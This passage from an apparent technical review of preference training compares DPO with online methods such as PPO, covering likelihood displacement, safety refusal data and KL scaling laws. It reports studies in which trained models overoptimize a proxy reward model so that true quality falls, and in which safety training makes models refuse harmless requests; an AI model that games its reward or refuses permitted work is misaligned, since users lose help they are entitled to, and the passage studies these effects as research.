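More recent work has tested DPO on larger models and on pairs with a clearer contrast. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They fine-tuned the base versions on ordinary instructions, then ran one pass of preference training over PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 27,000 examples with a safety label on each response. Each pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one.

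With these pairs, DPO made the models safer. Averaged over four benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, it was among the best methods at reducing the share of malicious prompts that produced unsafe output. The preferred responses still became much less likely in Gemma-2, the only model for which Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted their likelihood, so displacement can occur alongside better safety.

In these runs, DPO also made the models refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it lowered the general quality of their answers. In a separate test on Llama-3.1 with β at 0.01, quality fell so far that the safety score was meaningless. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute these problems to drift away from the reference model. Their own method, which penalizes changes in the likelihood of both responses, largely avoided the problems. But it also changes how much weight each pair gets, so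 the comparison can't isolate the effect of displacement.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a much smaller project. It describes three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO to make a Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the pairs set a good refusal against a harmful reply that the model had actually given. The training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. With so few requests, a model with a true refusal rate of 17% would still refuse none about one time in 20. This model had complied from the beginning, so it had few refusals to lose. Its failure shows that a large margin on the training pairs can be a poor guide to what a model will generate.

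Both projects used different data and different models from the SORRY-Bench experiment, so neither shows whether two-refusal pairs would have the same effect on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Why preferred responses may have to lose likelihood

Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. The forward-KL argument of Rafailov and colleagues gives a reason to expect displacement whenever developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses:

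$$\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \;=\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \;\le\; 0$$

Any change to the model, good or bad, therefore lowers this average, and with it the average implicit reward of the preferred responses.

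A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the reference model gives good, fair and poor answers with the probabilities in the table, and the preferred responses have the same mix. (A poor answer can be a preferred response if its rival was worse.)

| | Reference model | Improved model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fair answer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Poor answer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
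| Average log ratio of preferred responses | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For the improved model, the average is 0.5 log(0.80/0.50) + 0.3 log(0.15/0.30) + 0.2 log(0.05/0.20), or about −0.25. The good answer became more likely, but the average fell because the model now gives the other answers, which make up half of the preferred data, much less often. The worse model has the same average for the opposite reason. A fall in likelihood alone therefore can't be used to tell whether a model improved.

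Song and colleagues object that preferred responses often don't match the reference model's output. It's more natural to suppose that the reference model generated both responses in each pair and that people then labeled them. In that case the sample from the reference model consists of the preferred and dispreferred responses together, and the identity covers only their combined average:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y^-}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right] \;\approx\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

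When the starting model writes both responses, the preferred ones can gain likelihood as long as the dispreferred ones lose more. The SORRY-Bench pairs were generated this way, so forward KL can't explain why the preferred refusals became less likely. The identity also holds only for fresh samples. A model can memorize the responses it trains on and raise their likelihood, even while the average over new samples falls.

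Displacement extends to data the model was not trained on. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured likelihoods on the test set. On average, both the preferred and the dispreferred responses became less likely, although some individual responses became more likely.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether falling likelihoods were associated with better or worse output. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β, for 63 combinations in total. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. They plotted the win rate against the square root of the average fall in the log probability of held-out preferred responses, which approximates the square root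 of the forward KL.

The win rate first rose as preferred responses lost likelihood, and after a certain point it fell. The pattern appeared in the final models after one pass over the data, and also when the researchers added four checkpoints from earlier in each run. They described it with a curve that earlier work had fitted to online training:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the divergence, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. When *b* is positive, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines.

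This evidence doesn't establish Rafailov and colleagues' conclusion that falling likelihoods are necessary for improvement. The divergence measures how far a model has moved from its reference, and the best models in these runs had moved some distance. The experiment didn't include a method that moves a model equally far while keeping preferred responses likely, so it can't separate the effect of displacement from that of movement in general. It does show that summaries can improve despite some displacement.

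*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* followed the decline further on a newer model, running DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over the same kind of Reddit data, with β at 0.01. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained and starting models for 512 validation posts. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The preferred responses became less likely throughout training. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% did so again in each of the next three.

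After one pass, displacement had begun but quality had hardly changed. After four, the model was clearly worse than the one it started from. A DPO variant that reduced displacement kept its win rate at about 51% for all four passes, so it avoided the damage but didn't improve much on the starting model. These results, from a different model family, fit the downward half of the curve that Rafailov and colleagues found.

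### Moving probability to better responses outside the data

A fall in the likelihood of both responses is desirable if neither is very good. DPO can then raise the probability of a better unseen response if the model generalizes well.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, each with two numerical features. The model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The version below uses smaller rewards than theirs and sets β to 1. The data compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reward for $y_2$ is one unit higher, so people prefer it 73% of the time.

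| Response | In the data? | Features | Before | After DPO | Reward, pattern continues | Reward, pattern breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | Yes | (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | Yes | (½, ½) | 0.333 | 0.245 | 2 | 2 |
| $y_3$ | No | (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.665 | 3 | 0 |

To fit the preferences, DPO has to raise the score of $y_2$ by one unit relative to $y_1$, which it does by shifting weight from the first feature to the second. The response $y_3$ has even more of the second feature, so its score rises by another unit. As a result, the usually preferred response $y_2$ loses probability even though the model has learned the preference perfectly.

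If rewards follow the same straight line, this is the right outcome, because the average reward rises from 2 to about 2.58. But if the second feature is good only in moderation and $y_3$ has a true reward of 0, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.58, even though the data, loss and trained model are the same. Park and colleagues found that answer lengths doubled after DPO, which is plausibly a real case of this.

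Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses on average and raised the likelihood of the unseen best response. The same thing happened when they trained a reward model and optimized against it with an online method, so the drop in likelihood is not specific to offline training.

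For comparison, they removed the features, so that learning about one response gave no information about any other. The data covered half of 500 responses, each with a random reward between −10 and 10. DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen half. Those responses had an average reward of about zero, whereas the data was enough to identify seen responses with rewards close to 10.

This second simulation is less convincing than the first. If each response has its own free logit and training starts from equal probabilities, plain gradient descent on the DPO loss lowers the probability of unseen responses. Every update adds to one seen logit exactly what it takes from another, which can only increase the softmax denominator. The reported rise in their probability must come from how the researchers set up or optimized the model. The need for generalization is clear without the simulation,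 because if the data carries no information about a response, an increase in its probability is as likely to be bad as good.

Language models generalize in more complicated ways than a weighted sum of known features does. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. With many pairs, however, the updates interfered with one another, which they suggest as a possible cause of displacement. Earlier, Ren and Sutherland found that even paraphrases of the preferred response became less likely over a full DPO run. Generalization can therefore shift probability to better responses, but it doesn't guarantee that shift.

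### Mathematics and reasoning

When few responses are correct, most of the responses that could gain probability are wrong. Suppose the preferred response loses 0.20 probability and a share *q* of that goes to other acceptable answers. The chance of an acceptable answer then falls by 0.20(1 − *q*). The share might be 95% for an open question about travel, which makes the drop 0.01, but only 10% for a calculation, which makes it 0.18.

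A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer but many correct ways of writing out the solution. Moving probability from "so we get" to "this gives" is therefore harmless, while moving it from the right number to a wrong one is likely to make the rest of the solution wrong too. Preference pairs for mathematics often consist of a correct and an incorrect solution that share most of their steps, so the two responses can differ at only a few decisive tokens.

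Pal and colleagues (2024) linked displacement to lower accuracy on this kind of task in a study of pairs with nearly identical wording. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made the same link. Both groups added a term to the loss that directly rewards the likelihood of preferred responses. Results improved with that term, which supports the link, but the term also trains the model further on correct solutions, and that may explain some of the improvement.

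Ordinary chat data seems to do less damage to mathematical ability. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 74.91% to 73.62%. The difference is about 17 of the test's 1,319 problems and could be due to chance. The average over five benchmarks rose from 65.07 to 65.34.

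Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a form of DPO that adjusts for response length and adds a supervised term on the preferred responses. The supervised term largely kept those responses from losing likelihood, but the model still got worse at some tasks. A lower benchmark score after DPO is therefore not enough to diagnose displacement. Researchers also have to check whether correct solutions became less likely and what replaced them.

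### What separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones

The other replies available to the model matter more than the size of the fall in likelihood, which does not separate unsafe cases from harmless ones. In summarization, the alternatives to a preferred summary are mostly other summaries of the same post, so a moderate shift does little harm. On SORRY-Bench, Llama already complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts before training, so probability that left the refusals could shift to harmful replies.

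Displacement is more likely when the two responses are similar, but its consequences depend on which responses replace them. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both answers report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist. If both answers lose likelihood, the replacement will probably be another sentence about Dan and the coke. Two refusals can be just as similar, but if both lose likelihood, the likely replacements include a harmful answer.

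The two responses in a pair also have to differ in safety. In the experiments of Cherednichenko and Klypa, training on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response made models safer even as preferred responses lost likelihood. Such training pushes down the likelihood of unsafe text, whereas training on a pair of refusals pushes down the likelihood of one refusal, and this effect can spread to similar refusals. The experiments with these two kinds of pairs also differed in their starting models, the source of the responses and the amount of data, so the kind of pair is only the most plausible explanation for their opposite results. The length-normalized CHES score supports this explanation, since same-label pairs on SORRY-Bench tended to score higher than mixed pairs, and leaving out the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

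Longer training can make harmless displacement harmful, as it did with repeated passes over the Reddit summaries. This change is hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and either its loss or how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. The researchers could see that Llama had lost refusals, and that the Portuguese model had never gained them, only by sampling new replies and counting the refusals.

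## Offline and online training compared on the same preferences

An online method can train its reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO uses. In most direct comparisons the online method does better, though it isn't obvious that it should, because its extra steps add no human judgments. The size of the advantage varies widely, and researchers disagree about its cause.

### Safety training and competitive programming

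Xu and colleagues reported the largest gap. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Two evaluation models not used in training scored the results.

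| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Repeated DPO on fresh samples, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO on fresh samples, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
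| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released, and higher is better.

The extra fine-tuning used safe responses from SafeRLHF and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the starting model and the preference data. But fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the closer match may not account for the whole gain.

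Removing pairs of two unsafe responses also improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing both these and the pairs of two safe responses raised safety to 95.8% but sharply reduced helpfulness, because the safe pairs were the only ones ranked by helpfulness. The safety gains are consistent with the SORRY-Bench experiments, where training on pairs with matching labels also hurt safety.

In repeated DPO, the model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new model becomes the reference model for the next round. After two rounds, the safety rate was 99.7%, slightly above PPO's, but helpfulness never rose above −2.96. Refusing too often could produce this combination, although Xu and colleagues don't report refusal rates.

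The scores of 55.4% for DPO and 99.5% for PPO are from training on unfiltered data. For the main benchmark, Xu and colleagues used the filtered version of DPO, which reduces the gap to 3.7 points. PPO didn't need the filtering, but it did need careful tuning, because generating fresh responses doesn't guarantee an improvement. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on the easiest problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate rose to 44.4% once they normalized the advantages, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the model being trained.

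They also trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a harder set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 programs from the model, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten for the hidden tests. The pass rate was 15.2% before preference training, 22.4% after PPO, 0.0% after DPO and 3.2% after repeated DPO. The DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

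In this comparison, PPO and DPO differed in their feedback as well as in the source of their responses. PPO received a reward from running each new program against test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. Repeated DPO on APPS is a somewhat fairer test because it used test cases to label the model's own programs. The 34-billion-parameter model still fell from 38.6% to 34.2% on the easiest problems. However, when all five of the model's attempts at a problem were incorrect, the training used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so some of the data was still out of distribution for the model.

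Neither the safety test nor the code test measures the probability of unseen responses. The meaningless code suggests that probability moved to text unlike any program in the data, but Xu and colleagues didn't track the likelihood of the training programs or the meaningless code. On SafeRLHF, the unsafe replies could also have come from training on pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

### The same loss with stored and fresh responses

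DPO and PPO differ in their losses, their reward signals and the tuning they need. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training.

The experimenters replaced human judgment with a "golden" preference model, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the original comparisons. It relabeled every pair. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on the relabeled pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then ranked fresh responses two at a time. The golden model also judged the final quality of both versions, providing an exact standard that neither method could query during training.

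They measured quality as the win rate over 2,048 prompts against a fixed, strong opponent, and plotted it against KL distance from the starting model. The data came from summaries of Reddit posts, conversations about helpfulness, conversations about harmlessness, and user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

In both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased, the usual pattern of overoptimization. At equal KL distance, online training generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it but only one configuration for online training. However, models at the same KL distance can behave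 differently, and each win-rate estimate used only one response to each of 256 prompts.

Online training also produced models that ranked the stored pairs less accurately, even though their responses were better. When Tang and colleagues used the trained language models as classifiers, the offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while the online models stayed slightly below 50%. Online training keeps moving the model toward new responses and never requires it to fit the stored ones, so a low score on the stored pairs doesn't mean the training failed.

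The stored preferred responses became less likely in every condition, including online training, although they fell furthest offline. The online result is not quite likelihood displacement as defined earlier, because online training never used the stored responses as its preferred examples. The forward-KL argument predicts such a fall, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on all the stored responses. (Online training can also make correct responses that the model has just sampled less likely, which is a separate effect.)

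### Is coverage enough to explain the gap?

An online run produces many more responses than the original dataset contains, and they come from a model that keeps changing. Given the coverage theorems, this difference in data is an obvious possible cause of the gap. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the offline method all the data an online run had generated.

In one experiment, every batch of an online run was saved, including the preference model's labels. Training offline on the batches in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small hardware differences, because the starting model, the data and therefore the updates were the same. The saved pairs were then shuffled and used for another offline run. The shuffled dataset has the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, so its coverage is identical and only the order differs.

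Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three of the four datasets, leaving results little better than those of ordinary offline training. On Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data came close to matching online training. Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage alone can't explain the gap, and that a pair helps most if the model trains on it while likely to write similar responses. Partial shuffling supports this conclusion, since it did harm only when the amount of shuffling was large.

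High-quality responses alone did not make offline training effective. In another experiment, both responses in each pair came from a model that had finished online training and was far better than the starting model. The golden model labeled the pairs. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

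This is consistent with the theorems, which specify how much coverage a method needs for a guarantee. The shuffled-data test shows that two runs with the same coverage can still end differently after a limited number of updates.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that fine-tunes the model on the better response in each pair without pushing the other one down, and shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most when the loss has a negative gradient. Squeezing could be the reason, because training on shuffled data often pushes down responses that the model is already unlikely to give. This is a conjecture, since nobody measured squeezing in these runs.

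When Tang and colleagues enlarged the language model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data shrank considerably on two of the three datasets they tested. Coverage may therefore explain more of the online advantage in larger models. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly, so larger models alone may not close it.

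### On-policy sampling and the negative gradient

PPO learns from its own samples, and it also pushes down the ones with low scores. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, treat these as separate properties and sort training methods by whether they have each one:

| | With a negative gradient | Without a negative gradient |
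|---|---|---|
| **Responses from the current model** | PPO, REINFORCE, on-policy DPO | Online best-of-N, reward-weighted regression |
| **Stored responses** | DPO, IPO | Fine-tuning on preferred responses, offline best-of-N |

REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO. Best-of-N training fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring of several responses, and reward-weighted regression gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. A third property is how often a method reuses each sample before collecting new ones.

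To test these properties separately, Tajwar and colleagues built three tasks in which the true reward depends only on the length of the response:

- **Min Length.** The best response is as short as possible, which the reference model rarely produces.
- **Mode Length.** The best response has the average length in the data, which the reference model produces often.
- **Skew Length.** Short responses are again best, but most of the responses in the preference data are much shorter than the reference model's own.

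On Min Length and Skew Length, PPO learned faster and did better when its samples came from more recent versions of the model. On Mode Length, the age of the samples made little difference. DPO, which uses a negative gradient, also beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses on Min Length and Skew Length when both methods trained only on stored responses. The two methods roughly tied on Mode Length.

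On-policy sampling and the negative gradient also worked well together. On-policy DPO samples several responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to the best and worst. On Min Length and Skew Length, it beat offline DPO, PPO and the on-policy methods without a negative gradient, so the DPO loss is not inherently worse than PPO's, at least on these simple tasks. The negative gradient can cause likelihood displacement, but it also helps an offline method move away from a reference model that rarely gives good responses.

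Reusing each sample for a few updates did little harm. On Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of samples that the current model would no longer produce. Best-of-N improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that offline DPO made preferred responses more likely and dispreferred ones less likely when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both became less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the more distinct responses in UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 answer might be paired with one from GPT-3.5. Both the model and the dataset changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found that UltraFeedback's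 preferred responses became less likely under Llama 3-8B.

### Where DPO keeps up with PPO

On some data, the choice of method hardly affects safety. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The starting model had a safety score of 91.8, averaged over the ToxiGen and XSTest benchmarks.

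| Preference data | DPO safety score | PPO safety score |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO leads by 2.3 points on average, but the whole lead comes from Chatbot Arena. Without that dataset, DPO leads by a negligible 0.2 points. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies. If so, the drop in safety reflects a preference in the training pairs, which DPO may have learned more thoroughly than PPO. The drop would then not be evidence that DPO moved more probability to unseen responses.

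The starting model may explain why this gap is so much smaller than the one on SafeRLHF. Tülu 2 was already fairly safe, whereas Llama-2-7B gave unsafe responses more than half the time and had more room to improve. In the length tasks, too, the choice of method mattered most when good responses were rare under the reference model. But the two studies also differ in their data, tuning and safety measures, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

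On other tests, PPO led DPO by an average of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. Over all the benchmarks, PPO led by 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' replies directly on HH-RLHF. PPO's replies won 42% of the comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

### Varying the KL penalty

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, using a task in which almost every possible reply is invalid. They trained Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. A valid reply consists only of two coordinates in square brackets. About 90,000 listener judgments provided a score for every possible setting.

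With GRPO, each reply the model generated received this score, or −1 if its format was invalid. DPO trained on stored pairs built from the same scores. The dispreferred replies could include invalid ones, but only those the starting model had produced. The table shows the percentage of replies to requests about vocal clarity that were valid. This topic was absent from the training data.

| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
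|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that DPO makes the format collapse because it can't penalize new kinds of invalid replies. Their GRPO results are good evidence that online scoring can substitute for a KL penalty. Even without the penalty, every reply was valid, because any departure from the format immediately lowered the reward. However, a simple rule can recognize every invalid reply here, and a learned reward model is less reliable.

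The DPO results are harder to interpret. When β is zero, the DPO loss is log 2 for every model, so its gradient is zero and minimizing it can't change the model. The 0% in the first row may therefore be the starting model's rate under the short prompt used in these runs. If so, the other rows would show DPO partly learning the format rather than destroying it. The untrained models gave valid replies 54% and 100% of the time with a much longer prompt, but those figures aren't a suitable baseline for the short one.

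Equal values of β also don't imply equal KL distances, because DPO never computes the penalty that β controls in GRPO. Stylianou and colleagues don't report the KL distances. A larger β didn't always help DPO, either. When β rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the larger model's valid replies fell from 69% to 10%.

The best result came from applying DPO after GRPO, which raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60 and kept all its replies valid. A score of 1 corresponds to the listeners' favorite setting for a request. Four more runs averaged 0.58. The result depended on which GRPO model DPO started from, though. DPO lowered the scores of two other GRPO models of the same size to 0.40 and 0.27, and it raised a third's score but reduced its valid replies to 78%.

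### Why online training might do better

In theory, an online method may have no advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that fitting a reward model and optimizing it perfectly leads to the same solutions as DPO if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions. The version of the result with a reference model also assumes that the language model can represent the best solution. This fits the earlier observation that DPO and PPO solutions coincide when every reference probability is positive and rewards are unbounded.

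Their experiments didn't match this prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The reward models started from the same fine-tuned model as offline DPO, with one layer added, and trained on the same pairs. For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed a pair. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries when both methods used the same settings and number of updates.

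Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. A second pass over the original pairs was less effective, so extra training time doesn't explain the difference. The reward model had learned something from the pairs that the policy hadn't learned through DPO.

Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons:

- **Better control of the distance from the reference model.** Online and offline training used the same regularization and still differed. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had also failed to close the gap completely in earlier work.
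- **Easier optimization with more samples.** Nearly tripling the amount of online data by adding prompts hardly changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The advantage remained when every training response came from the same fine-tuned model.

They consider these factors insufficient on their own, though some may contribute. They did find that explicit reward models were better than DPO's implicit reward at ranking unseen pairs and at picking the best of several new summaries.

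They favor the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches for a language model that does well by that rule. Offline training searches among all the language models that fit the preference pairs, including ones that correspond to no simple rule. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one of the language model's size.

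In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute the related claim that implicit rewards rank responses poorly because the same model must also learn to write good ones. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the implicit model generated no correct routes. A model can therefore learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones. This removes one reason for expecting poor rankings but doesn't rule out the broader explanation of Swamy and colleagues, which concerns the quality of what the trained model writes.

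Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole response. If training changes only its final layer, one step on a pair changes the score of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

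The score rises if the new response's representation is closer in direction to the preferred response's than to the dispreferred response's. Since these representations often capture meaning, the score of a paraphrase can rise even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

The implicit reward is a sum of token log probabilities, so how it changes during training also depends on which tokens the responses share. If "Sure" and "Certainly" are both plausible first words, making "Sure" more likely makes "Certainly" less likely, although the two words mean the same thing. For one-token responses with fixed hidden embeddings, Razin and colleagues proved that training never improves how the implicit reward ranks two tokens that are absent from the training pairs. As in the squeezing analysis, the update leaves the logits of those tokens unchanged, so the ranking accuracy on them remains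 at exactly 50%.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data contained four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred ones that disagreed. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases not seen in training, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Because the implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities, this means that in nearly every pair, the agreeing paraphrase had become less likely relative to the disagreeing one than it was under the reference model. In online training, an explicit reward model would have corrected this as soon as the language model produced such responses.

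The pattern from the eight-response experiment also appeared in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, a real dataset with far more responses. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on ordinary test pairs, and usually on paraphrased or translated pairs too. Implicit reward models did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains for these models. Razin and colleagues compared only how well the reward models ranked responses, so the experiments don't show how much a more accurate ranking would improve a model trained online.

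The shuffled-data test limits how much of the gap this can explain, because its offline runs used labels from an explicit preference model and still did worse than the online run on most datasets. Swamy and colleagues correctly argue that fresh samples can't add information about human preferences, since they are labeled by a reward model trained on the old pairs. But the shuffled runs had exactly the same information as the online run, so a difference in information can't explain the gap between them. A better reward model and well-timed samples may therefore each contribute to the online advantage.

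## What KL distance does and does not predict

For a given method and starting model, KL distance predicts fairly well how quality will change as training continues. It is much less reliable for comparing different methods. For instance, Tang and colleagues found that online training usually beat offline training at the same KL distance.

### The fitted curve for online training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as their standard of true quality, because human judgments would have cost too much. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

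The gold score rose at first and then fell. In training with PPO, the gain over the starting model followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where *d* is the square root of the KL distance. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to offline training. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL distance is about 20 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural), then falls to 1.40 at 60 nats and to zero at 148. The formula can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

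Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked higher and at a greater distance, while *a* hardly changed. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion.

Best-of-*n* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* responses without any training, followed a different curve, with a gain of *d*(*a* − *bd*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). PPO needed far more KL than best-of-*n* both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have done.

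More preference data also improved the gold score, but they found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the starting model's probabilities don't depend on them. If the KL distance is at most *K*, the average gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive *t*. Minimizing over *t* gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains why quality can rise with the square root of KL.

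The number of comparisons, *M*, also limits the best achievable gain to an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Increasing the KL distance beyond about log *M* nats therefore can't raise it further, and with 300,000 comparisons that is about 13 nats. The limit applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including offline ones, but it assumes that rewards are independent, whereas a real model can learn about one response from comparisons between others.

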